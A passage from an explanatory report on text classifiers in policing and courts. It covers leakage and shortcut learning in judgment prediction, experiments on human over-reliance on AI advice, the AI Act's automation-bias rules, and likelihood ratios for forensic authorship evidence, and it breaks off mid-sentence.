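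Civio had been asking for technical details since February 2023. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to provide them, but the ministry sent only links to press releases about the launch and an award. After VeriPol ended, the ministry also refused to release figures on its use. The most important figures, on the program's accuracy in everyday work, may not exist, because police managers told Martínez Garay's team in 2022 that nobody had studied it.

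## Are the words that predict a court's judgment legal reasons?

VeriPol's weights partly reflected how police officers write reports, and research on predicting judgments has a similar problem with how courts write. A classifier reads a description of a case and predicts the outcome, and readers can easily mistake the words behind the prediction for the court's reasons. Most of the evidence concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments set out the facts and the legal reasoning in separate sections. Researchers usually give the classifier only the facts and have it predict whether the Court found a violation.

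### Who writes the facts

Court staff draft the facts section while a case is under way. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that the staff finalise it only after the judges have decided. The staff may therefore leave out details that did not matter to the decision and emphasise those that did, which would allow a classifier to recognise the outcome from how the facts are told.

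The 2016 University College London study by Aletras and colleagues, which reached 79 per cent accuracy, had a more direct leak. Its input still included passages of the Court's arguments that referred to the outcome, according to Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. In 2021 they proposed that researchers use the term "forecasting" only if the input text existed before the decision, and "classifying" otherwise.

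The researchers could compare the two tasks because the Court sends some applications, along with a summary of the facts, to the government concerned, often years before the judgment, and publishes the summaries. They trained models on the same cases using either these summaries or the facts in the final judgments. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, report that the best model had an F1 score of 0.92 with the final facts and 0.64 with the early summaries. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the summaries give only the applicant's account, while the final facts also cover the state's. But a lawyer forecasting a judgment would have the same incomplete information. Only 12 of the 171 papers Medvedeva and McBride reviewed used data suitable for predicting future decisions.

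A few telltale phrases can be enough for a prediction. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using summaries that a language model extracted from the judgments. Their linear model had 5,000 three-word phrases as features. A language model identified 200 of these, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the result.

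| Phrases available to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.1 |
| All 5,000 in training, but not the 200 in testing | 60.9 |
| Only the other 4,800 | 61.6 |

Legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51, less than the model with only the 200 phrases. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use such phrases when they are available but can also get useful information without them. However, their list of phrases is unreliable. Two lawyers checked a sample of 30 phrases, and one agreed with the language model on 67 per cent and the other on 53 per cent. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which describes a type of wage claim, so the phrase's weight may only mean that such claims often succeed. The other 4,800 phrases may also include giveaways that the language model missed, so the score of 61.6 does not prove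 that the remaining information was legally relevant.

### Removing what experts call irrelevant

Santosh and colleagues found equally crude giveaways in a widely used dataset of human rights cases. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", 2,608 were inadmissible, meaning the Court rejected them without examining the complaint, for example because the applicant missed a deadline. The facts of these cases almost always begin with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other cases, that information is in a separate section that the dataset leaves out. As a result, the word "represented" occurs in 68 per cent of the "no violation" cases and 17 per cent of the "violation" cases. Inserting the word into the facts of a violation case reversed the predictions of trained neural networks.

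A faithful explanation would highlight "represented", and a reader might conclude that applicants with lawyers are more likely to lose. Paragraph numbers also helped predict the judgment, because the facts start at a higher number when another section comes before them. A network trained on text with these numbers had an F1 score of 81, which fell to 51 when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases.

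Santosh and colleagues then used a legal expert's knowledge to correct the network:

1. Train small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words.
2. Remove the words that the trees used, train new trees, and repeat.
3. Have an expert on the Court sort the collected words into relevant and irrelevant ones.
4. Retrain the network so that its internal representation of a case predicts the outcome but does not reveal whether the irrelevant words occur.

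For the last step, they attached additional classifiers that tried to detect the irrelevant words, the length of the text and the country involved. The network's training minimised

outcome error − Σ λₖ × (error of additional classifier k)

where λₖ determines how much each distraction counts. The network therefore improved when it predicted outcomes better and when the additional classifiers did worse.

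The expert counted a word as relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning by itself. For predicting whether there was any violation, the words the expert listed as irrelevant included "represented", "national", "lawyer" and "paragraph". For predicting which articles of the Convention a state had violated, they included "arrested", "detained" and "hearing". The test is strict, since a complaint about unlawful detention would almost have to contain the word "detained", and a word's legal relevance often depends on the rest of the sentence.

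The researchers measured the network's agreement with legal experts on 50 cases in which the experts had marked the relevant paragraphs. If the experts had marked ten paragraphs, the researchers took the ten that integrated gradients ranked highest and counted the matches. When the network predicted which articles a state had violated, agreement was 40.1 per cent before any correction, not much better than the 36.7 per cent expected from random choice. Removing paragraph numbers raised agreement to 41.9 per cent, and all the corrections together raised it to 46.0 per cent, while the F1 score fell only from 69.3 to 68.3.

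Removing the distractions therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but more than half of the top paragraphs still differed from the experts' choices. Some of this disagreement may come from how it was measured. The experts had marked paragraphs that supported the applicants' allegations, which are not necessarily the ones that decided the case, and nobody had established how much different experts would agree with each other.

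### Changed explanations and unequal treatment

Readers could mistake a change in a model's explanations for a sign that the model has become fairer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* tested this on 11,000 cases from the Court, using LegalBERT, a language model pretrained on legal texts. LegalBERT predicted which of ten Convention articles were at issue. The study calls its labels alleged violations, but according to Santosh and colleagues, this version of the dataset records the violations the Court found.

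The attempt to reduce bias used the stereotype content model, a theory from psychology that people stereotype groups by how warm and how competent they seem. During training, a penalty pushed apart the network's representations of 38 pairs of opposite words for these traits. The researchers trained the network five times with the penalty and five times without it, using different random seeds. The table shows the averages.

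| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap between groups, by gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap between groups, by ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| SHAP sufficiency at 5% of tokens (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.170 |

The gap between two groups in how often the network predicts a violation, averaged over seven articles, hardly changed. Sufficiency, the change in the score when only the top-ranked tokens remain, got worse in all five runs, and the trend was the same with integrated gradients. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have noticed a clear change but learned nothing about fairness. Pairing the same words at random had a similar effect, with sufficiency rising from 0.123 to 0.162 and the gaps staying flat, so the change in the explanations did not come from the theory about warmth and competence.

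The sufficiency figures are questionable. Without the penalty, sufficiency was about 0.13 whether the researchers kept 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the tokens, although keeping ten times as many important tokens should bring the score closer to the original. SHAP used only 128 altered versions of texts with up to 512 tokens, so its rankings may have been mostly noise. If so, sufficiency may mainly reflect how each network reacts to an almost blank text.

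The groups were also approximate. The researchers assigned cases to them by keywords such as "Roma" and "refugee", which do not always describe the applicant. The split by gender was 931 cases to 69. The penalty never reduced the gap, so the study cannot show whether explanations would reveal a correction that worked.

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, had already found little connection between fairness and explainability on 4,500 cases from the same corpus. They compared cases against Eastern European states with cases against other states. Four methods meant to make the model fairer left its faithfulness score between 77.0 and 78.8, compared with 77.4 for the ordinary model. Three other methods, which forced the model to predict from a short rationale, raised the overlap with reference rationales from 48.8 per cent to between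 50.9 and 57.1 per cent. They did not narrow the gap in F1 scores between the two groups, but that gap was already only 0.2 points for the ordinary model.

Explanations can still expose a bias that depends on recognisable words. Brandl and colleagues also trained models on short biographies in which every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man. The explanations attributed the prediction "nurse" largely to words like "she" and "her", and the ordinary model's F1 score for male nurses was zero. Replacing gendered words and names with neutral ones raised that score to 61.5. The explanations helped locate the problem, but measuring its severity required separate scores for men and women.

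### Right outcomes on wrong grounds

Even when researchers know the legal rule exactly, a network can predict outcomes well without learning all of it. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) expresses the Dutch law on wrongful acts as a logical formula with ten yes-or-no facts. One condition, imputability, is that people must pay for damage only if the act is attributable to them through their own fault, a statute or common opinion. The ten facts allow 1,024 different cases, and the rule imposes a duty to pay in 112 of them.

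Networks trained on 500 cases gave the right answer 98 to 99 per cent of the time on an ordinary test. Steging and colleagues then tested the imputability condition separately, using the 128 cases that meet every other condition. In 16 of these, the act is not imputable and nobody has to pay. Networks with three hidden layers wrongly imposed a duty to pay 87.5 per cent of the time in those 16 cases. The reported overall accuracy on this test, 91 to 94 per cent, would instead imply an error rate of roughly 50 to 70 per cent for those cases. By either figure, the networks had largely failed to learn the condition.

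The ordinary test could not reveal this, because most cases that fail on imputability also fail another condition. Of the 912 cases without a duty to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone. The test set contained equal numbers of cases with and without a duty, so a network that did not use imputability but applied the rest of the rule perfectly would still classify 99.1 per cent of cases correctly.

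Better training cases can help. A second example used a fictional welfare benefit with six conditions. Networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases were 50 to 53 per cent accurate on the condition about pensionable age, little better than chance. A network trained on cases in which rejected applicants failed only one condition reached 86 per cent.

These experiments used artificial tables, not texts, and the method requires a rule that can be written as a formula. In cases about free expression, the Court asks whether a restriction was "necessary in a democratic society", and no formula can generate test cases for that standard. Lawyers could still write pairs of realistic cases that differ in one legally important fact and check whether the prediction changes as it should.

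### Arguing from legal factors

Researchers in AI and law have long worked on an alternative: a program that identifies the legally relevant factors in a case and then builds arguments from them. HYPO, a system from the 1980s, generated arguments using counterexamples and hypothetical cases. Suppose a builder leaves a ladder on a cycle path and a cyclist falls over it. The program would first determine whether there was damage, whether the ladder caused it, and whether the act was unlawful and imputable to the builder. It would then apply the Dutch rule to those answers.

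Word weights leave out the argument from the facts to the legal conclusion, which is part of a justification. When a program provides that argument, a lawyer can check whether the program applied the right rule and considered every condition and exception. The argument belongs to the context of justification, so it can be sound regardless of how the program arrived at it.

But the rule cannot establish that leaving the ladder there was the builder's fault. Someone has to judge from the facts whether that factor is present, and a program that does so from a text is another classifier, which needs sound labels and known error rates. Errors also accumulate. If a decision depends on five factors and the program gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right in only 59 per cent of cases.

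Medvedeva and McBride make a related objection to a system that Collenette and colleagues say predicts decisions on the right to a fair trial. The system works through a tree of factors, but the user has to supply the basic ones, and only a judge can settle those with authority. A classifier could supply them instead, but a court would then need evidence for each of its answers. Separate answers are at least easier to dispute than a predicted outcome. For example, a builder can respond to a finding of fault with a witness who saw someone else move the ladder.

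Large language models can now identify the factors and write the argument in one reply. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent free-expression cases. In these cases, the Court asks whether the state interfered with free expression and whether the interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary. Even when not told to follow these steps, GPT-5.4 included them 96 per cent of the time.

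GPT-5.4's predictions were much less impressive. Depending on the instructions, it was right in 17 or 18 of 22 cases (77 to 82 per cent), while always answering "violation" would have been right in 17. It did no better than this even though it had received the facts from the final judgments and a list of the precedents that the Court cited. Three law students rated how fully its reasoning covered each step, compared with the Court's. The average was 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. Reasoning that looked complete therefore did not guarantee a correct prediction, although most ratings were near the top of the scale, which would hide a moderate relationship between completeness and accuracy.

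GPT-5.4's weaknesses were mostly in applying the steps to the facts. *Tergek v Türkiye* concerned a restriction on printouts sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, and it found the restriction proportionate. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. In one version of its answer, it also relied on a Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, even though Türkiye's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding.

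Some developers have added automatic checks. Raina and colleagues mention LegalReasoner, a 2025 system that verifies and corrects each step of a prediction in Hong Kong cases. But a program that checks whether the facts meet a legal standard is making the same kind of classification, so its results also need testing against human judgment. Raina and colleagues had three language models grade GPT-5.4's reasoning, and the models' grades agreed with one another more than the law students' grades did. However, the models' ratings of how fully the reasoning covered each step correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

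## Do explanations make officers and judges trust a classifier too much?

The law students who graded GPT-5.4 rated its reasoning almost as complete when its prediction was wrong as when it was right. A judge who took complete-looking reasons as a sign of accuracy would accept many wrong predictions. Researchers call accepting a system's wrong output over-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can cause it. People can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, and reject output that is right.

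### How experiments measure over-reliance

Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 crime reports, and two officers each accept 80 of its outputs. The first accepts the 80 correct outputs and rejects the 20 wrong ones. The second accepts 64 correct outputs and 16 wrong ones, which is 80 per cent of each kind, so her acceptance does not depend on whether the classifier is right. Both officers agree with the classifier equally often, but the first is right on all 100 reports and the second on only 68.

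To measure excessive trust in a classifier, researchers need cases with known answers, so they can count how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. They also need a comparison group that decides without the classifier, because some people would have made the same mistakes on their own.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) shows how much total agreement can hide. In its experiment, 48 Americans with no special expertise saw profiles of offenders and decided whether to grant or deny parole. They decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts, and exactly half of the recommendations were right.

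The study measured automation bias as total agreement, which was 58.9 per cent when participants saw only the recommendation and 56.6 per cent when they also saw the chart. The difference was not significant. The two rates that matter can be calculated by combining these figures with the participants' accuracy.

| Condition | Agreement with right advice | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
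| Deciding alone (agreement by coincidence) | 60% | 40% |
| With a recommendation | 68% | 49% |
| With a recommendation and a bias chart | 66% | 47% |

The recommendation raised agreement by 8 to 10 percentage points whether it was right or wrong, so it swayed people without making them more accurate. The chart slightly lowered agreement in both cases.

Daish and colleagues also conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but most of the apparent improvement could come from differences in how many decisions participants made. On average, a participant's accuracy differed between black and white candidates by 26.6 percentage points when deciding alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with charts. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance alone produces larger average gaps when there are fewer decisions. The researchers had judged from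 a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results. However, someone with a 60 per cent chance of being right about each candidate, regardless of race, would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points.

### Highlighted words

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on highlighted words. Online workers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people can hardly do by themselves. In each version of the task, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each. A linear classifier labelled about 87 per cent of the reviews correctly. Some participants saw its prediction, and some of these also saw the review's ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in shades of blue.

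| What participants saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and the highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The highlights appear to have helped, but anyone who follows such an accurate classifier more often will score better, even without learning to recognise its mistakes. Participants who saw the highlights accepted 78.7 per cent of the predictions. Given their accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 79 per cent of the right predictions and 74 per cent of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found that this difference was not statistically significant. People who saw random words highlighted accepted 73.4 per cent of the predictions, which was also more than people accepted without highlights, so part of the effect did not depend on which words the classifier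 used.

Many other studies have the same weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI alone would have done better still. Its own experiments therefore used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In these, 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

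On the beer reviews, participants were right 82 per cent of the time alone and the AI 84 per cent. Participants who saw the AI's prediction and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and adding words highlighted by LIME left accuracy at 88 per cent. Explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall figure does not show. The same happened on the logic questions, where a researcher had written a short supporting argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

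For book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to a human reader, so participants may have noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less.

People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested 36 people who were studying or researching computer science. The participants predicted a detector's decisions on one set of documents, studied explanations for another set, and then predicted the first set again. They rated LIME's explanations the most useful, but the accuracy of those who had seen them fell from 74.1 to 64.4 per cent. SHAP and a method that produces if-then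 rules made no significant difference. The experiment measured how well people understood the detector and did not test whether they accepted its mistakes, but it suggests that a police force should not choose an explanation method by asking officers which one they find helpful.

### Willingness to accuse

Whether people accept a classifier's output also depends on what action it calls for. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,040 online participants each read one statement about someone's weekend plans and decided whether it was a lie. They knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

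A text classifier trained on such statements was right 67 per cent of the time. It labelled 81 per cent of the lies and 47 per cent of the true statements as lies. It gave a verdict without an explanation, and according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants did not learn how accurate it was. The published percentages correspond to the following counts for three groups of 510 people.

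| Group | Accusations | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| People could buy the verdict for £0.05 | 162 | 83 | 79 |

When everyone saw the verdict, accusations rose by more than half, and nearly all the extra ones were correct. When people had to ask for the verdict, only 31 per cent did, but false accusations were about a third more common than without the classifier. When the verdict was "lie", 85 per cent of those who had asked for it accused, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw it without asking. In a fourth group, the experimenters refused every request for a verdict. People who had asked were not significantly more likely to accuse than those who had not, so those who wanted the classifier's help did not seem much more suspicious to begin with.

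VeriPol also showed a score only when an investigator pressed a button. If investigators behave like these participants, those who choose to run such a tool will more readily accept that a flagged report is false than colleagues who see a score on every report.

Even so, 60 per cent of the people who saw an unrequested verdict of "lie" did not make the accusation. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found similar reluctance among 373 online participants who read statements about car accidents, operations and missed deadlines. A fictitious AI, either 54 or 89 per cent accurate, rated each statement on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants then rated it on the same scale. On average, when the AI rated a statement a lie, participants rated it 19 points out of 100 closer to the truth than the AI had, but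 when the AI rated it true, they rated it only 5 points closer to a lie. They also moved further from an accusation when the AI was more confident.

That last result may be partly arithmetic, because someone who ignored the AI and rated every statement as probably true would also differ most from the AI's ratings where it was most confident that a statement was a lie. But the participants' changes made the accurate AI's ratings worse. On a measure of how well ratings separate lies from true statements, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.90 alone, and the people who saw its ratings scored 0.76. Loconte and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a classifier was 69 per cent accurate alone, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

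Officers' hesitation to accuse people of lying protects real robbery victims. It also makes a good classifier less useful for finding false reports, so a police force that wants fewer wrong accusations may have to accept more undetected lies.

### Police officers and judges

Officers have knowledge and habits that online workers lack. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. Participants chose where to send a patrol, using a map, investigation notes and an AI assistant's suggestion. The assistant explained its suggestion in text, in pictures, in both or not at all. It was right in four of the eight rounds, though the researchers had to assume which location was correct.

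Among the retired officers, average trust was 61 on a scale from −100 to 100 for those who saw text and pictures together, and 41 for the rest. With 12 officers divided among four conditions, one unusually trusting officer could have produced much of that difference. None of the explanations affected trust among the 180 participants without police experience. Explanations did not make either group better at accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Twelve of the participants without police experience said they went along with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow. Half of the retired officers said they worked out their own answer before looking at the assistant's, and some officers valued its suggestion when it matched their own thinking. An explanation may therefore increase an officer's confidence in a suspicion without giving any independent support for it.

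The evidence on serving judges is more reassuring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on decision aids, mostly American risk scores, and found no sign that judges use them as shortcuts. The first randomised field trial gave some judges the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Judges who saw it followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, though they might have made many of the same decisions anyway. Their decisions were no more or less accurate about reoffending than those of judges without the scores. This could be because judges used the scores very little, or because some made better decisions with them and others made worse ones.

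Other studies in the review show that judges often overrule the software. In Virginia, its influence on sentencing declined over time. Overruling it does not always improve decisions. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants who lived in another state, although living out of state poorly predicted how defendants would behave if released.

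Judges do defer to some advice. Older research cited in the review found that judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. So a classifier that influences the prosecutor could affect the judge's decision even if the judge never sees its score and would have distrusted it.

### Why the results differ

How much people over-rely on a classifier depends largely on whether they can check its output. A reader can see that a book review is negative whatever the AI predicts, and highlights may direct attention to the sentence that proves it. Readers can't tell from a hotel review whether the writer stayed at the hotel, so participants had little besides the classifier to rely on. Judges have a case file and can question the people in court, which gives them grounds to overrule a score.

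Explanations plausibly reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier, but the book-review results are limited evidence for this. Bansal and colleagues compared tasks that differed in several ways, and did not vary how hard it was to check answers within one task. Their participants also learned after every answer whether it was right, which police officers rarely do.

A reviewer can usually tell whether an email is relevant to a lawsuit by reading the passage a classifier highlights, but an officer can't tell whether a robbery happened by reading the highlighted words in a statement. Explanations are therefore most likely to cause over-reliance when classifiers are used to assess credibility, where a wrong output can also lead police to treat a victim as a suspect.

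The research on judges does not rule out that explanations cause too much trust in text classifiers, because it mainly concerns scores calculated from a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. The experiments with online workers did test the added effect of highlighted words, but those workers have no legal training, no case file and no responsibility for a real person. Their rates of acceptance are therefore poor estimates of how often officers or judges would accept a wrong output.

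### Is awareness enough?

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias only by requiring makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law had named a cognitive bias. They warn that makers may treat a notice in the manual as enough to meet this duty. Because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, they argue that courts should read it as requiring measures that reduce over-reliance.

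The experiments support this reading, because giving people information was often not enough to make them respond correctly. In the parole experiment, charts warning of bias barely changed how often people followed wrong advice. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the classifier was only 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss. Those participants accepted its predictions more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy.

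The Act also places the duty only on the system's maker, although the police force using the system can help prevent the problem too. Fatigue, workload, training and screen design all contribute to automation bias. The maker controls the screen and the instructions, but the police force decides how many reports an officer must review in a shift. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign people with the necessary competence and training, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that this requirement includes making staff aware of the bias. They also point out that pressure to avoid over-reliance could lead makers to design systems that people overrule too often.

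Enforcement will be difficult because one wrong decision does not show that an officer relied on the software too much, since the officer might have made the same mistake without it. Court judgments also lack an independent standard of correctness, because only another legal procedure can establish that a judgment was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the officer had been told about the bias and check time stamps for decisions made too quickly for proper attention.

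### Changes to the display and the workflow

The wording of an accuracy statement is the easiest thing to change. Lai and Tan falsely told participants that a classifier was 50 per cent accurate. When they added that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times", participants accepted about 10 per cent fewer predictions. Plain counts therefore seem to help people understand that a classifier is unreliable, although participants who saw them were only about as sceptical as people given no accuracy figure. The participants' own accuracy also fell by about 7 per cent, because the classifier was much better than they had been told.

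Showing people the highlights without the prediction leaves more of the judgment to them, but it raised accuracy only slightly above guessing. Some of that gain may have come from the examples participants saw in training. One participant noticed that the fake review in those examples had many highlighted uses of "my" and looked for the same pattern in other reviews.

A display can also present evidence against the prediction. Bansal and colleagues highlighted words for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was below about 89 per cent, and words for only the predicted answer when it was higher. People followed the uncertain predictions less often, as intended, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. They still had to work out the right answer after rejecting the AI's, and when the AI was highly confident but wrong, they saw highlights only for the wrong answer. Replacing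 LIME's highlights with better ones chosen by a researcher produced no significant improvement.

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to make people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to decide first. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues that found them effective. But participants in the patrol experiment chose a location before they saw the assistant's choice, and they still did not learn when to trust it. Deciding first gives an officer an independent opinion to compare with the output, but it does not provide the evidence to tell which is right.

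A police force could test its own officers instead of relying on results from online workers. It could use closed cases in which strong evidence later showed what had happened, including some that the classifier got wrong. It could then randomly assign officers to see no score, the score alone, or the score with highlighted words. If the highlights made officers accept more wrong scores as well as more right ones, and by the same amount, the force would have good reason to remove the highlights from officers' screens and keep them for auditors.

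## What must be shown before a classifier's output counts as evidence in court?

A prosecutor who wants a jury to hear a classifier's score has to show that the score is reliable, even though an officer may use a doubtful one to decide which report to read first. Authorship is a good example of how to show reliability, because researchers have developed ways to measure the strength of authorship evidence.

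### Shared habits and how common they are

Forensic linguists assume that each person has an idiolect, a personal way of using language that stays fairly stable from one text to the next. Besides the frequency of common words, the features they compare include short sequences of characters, punctuation, spelling and sentence complexity, according to Mikros. A widely used measure, Burrows's Delta, combines the frequencies of many common words:

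Delta = average of | zᵢ(disputed text) − zᵢ(suspect's text) |

Here zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which a text's use of word i differs from the average in a collection of texts. If "of" is 1.2 standard deviations above average in a disputed letter and 1.0 above average in the suspect's emails, the word adds a difference of 0.2. A low Delta means the two texts are similar. Delta can show which of several candidates' writing is closest to the letter, but not how often a stranger's writing would come just as close.

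A list of features shared by two texts also does not show how many other possible authors would share them. In the Unabomber case, twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", connected an anonymous manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's writings. Millions of people use each of these, so only the combination could point to one author. Such a list is persuasive because anyone can confirm that "clearly" occurs in both texts, but an expert who searches only for similarities will find some between almost any two texts.

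### The likelihood ratio

Suppose someone at an American company receives a threatening letter that spells "colour" with a "u". The suspect grew up in Britain and uses that spelling 80 per cent of the time. Among the other possible authors, the probability is 2 per cent. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the suspect wrote it) / P(evidence if someone else did) = 0.80 / 0.02 = 40

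The spelling is 40 times as probable if the suspect wrote the letter. To get from there to the probability that the suspect wrote it, Bayes' rule also needs the odds before anyone considered the spelling:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect is the author at 1 to 1,000, the spelling raises them to 40 to 1,000, a probability of about 4 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 other equally likely authors, about 20 would have written "colour", so the suspect is one of roughly 21 people who fit the spelling.

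The prosecutor's fallacy is the common mistake of treating the chance that another author would have used a word as the chance that another author wrote the text. In this example, there is a 2 per cent chance that another author would have written "colour", but a 96 per cent chance that another author wrote the letter.

Differences from the suspect's usual spelling also count as evidence. If the letter had used "color", the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.2, which favours another author by roughly five to one. The ratio also depends on who else could have written the letter. If the letter mentions facts known only to a team in which 20 per cent of people use British spelling, the ratio for "colour" falls from 40 to 4, although the suspect's habits are the same.

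The prior odds of authorship depend on evidence that a linguist has no special ability to judge, such as who had a motive. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds that an expert should report only the likelihood ratio and leave the judge or jury to decide who wrote the text.

### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

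Suppose the letter also contains "favourite", which has the same probabilities as "colour", 0.80 for the suspect and 0.02 for someone else. Multiplying the two ratios would be wrong, because people who write "colour" nearly always write "favourite" as well. It would give 1,600 and raise the probability that the suspect wrote the letter from 4 to 62 per cent. If 95 per cent of people who write "colour" also write "favourite", and the rate is the same for the suspect as for anyone else, the probability of both spellings is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 for the suspect and 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 for someone else. The ratio for both together is still 40, so the second word adds no evidence.

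Multiplying the likelihood ratios for separate features is correct only if the features are independent of each other under both hypotheses. Features of language rarely are, so software that treats them as independent can greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) examines LambdaG, a program that adds up a separate contribution from every word of a disputed text. Its raw scores are logarithms of likelihood ratios, so a score of 4 should mean 10,000 to 1. Many scores in the study were between 50 and 100, and one exceeded 3,300. No evidence about writing style could justify even a score of 50, which represents a ratio of 1 followed by 50 zeros to 1.

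Repetition makes the problem worse, because the program counts each use of a habit as new evidence. An impostor can exploit this. Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife Debbie, noticed that she used many semicolons and copied the habit, but he used them even more often than she did. Each extra semicolon would have raised such a program's estimate of the probability that Debbie was the author.

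### From a score to a calibrated ratio

Most authorship programs produce a similarity score, which has no direct meaning as evidence. Calibration converts it into a likelihood ratio, usually as follows:

1. Collect pairs of texts with known authors, some by the same author and some by different ones, that resemble the texts in the case.
2. Run the program on every pair.
3. Use logistic regression to fit a line, log(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score, giving the two kinds of pair equal weight.
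4. Apply this formula to the score for the disputed text.

With invented values of α = −3 and β = 5, a score of 0.9 gives a base-10 log ratio of 1.5, or a ratio of about 32. A score of 0.4 gives a log ratio of −1, or a ratio of 0.1, which favours a different author by ten to one.

Barlow and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, in a test with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, 90 per cent of the pairs with a likelihood ratio of about 9 should be by the same author.

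The probabilities that other classifiers produce include the base rate in the training data, so they are not likelihood ratios either. The tenant's threat score of 0.81 means odds of about 4.3 to 1. Officers had labelled 20 per cent of the training messages as threats, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. Dividing 4.3 by 0.25 gives a ratio of about 17, which would still need testing on disputes like the tenant's.

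The choice of pairs in the first step affects the result. Real threats are rare, so a linguist may have to use ordinary emails. For the different-author pairs, the linguist can match either the disputed text or the suspect's texts with texts by other people, or leave the case texts out entirely. Barlow and colleagues note that these choices can produce systematically different ratios and that little research shows which is best, so an opposing expert can challenge them.

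### How researchers test the ratios

To validate a program, researchers need further pairs that they did not use to build or calibrate it. The standard measure of error is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr:

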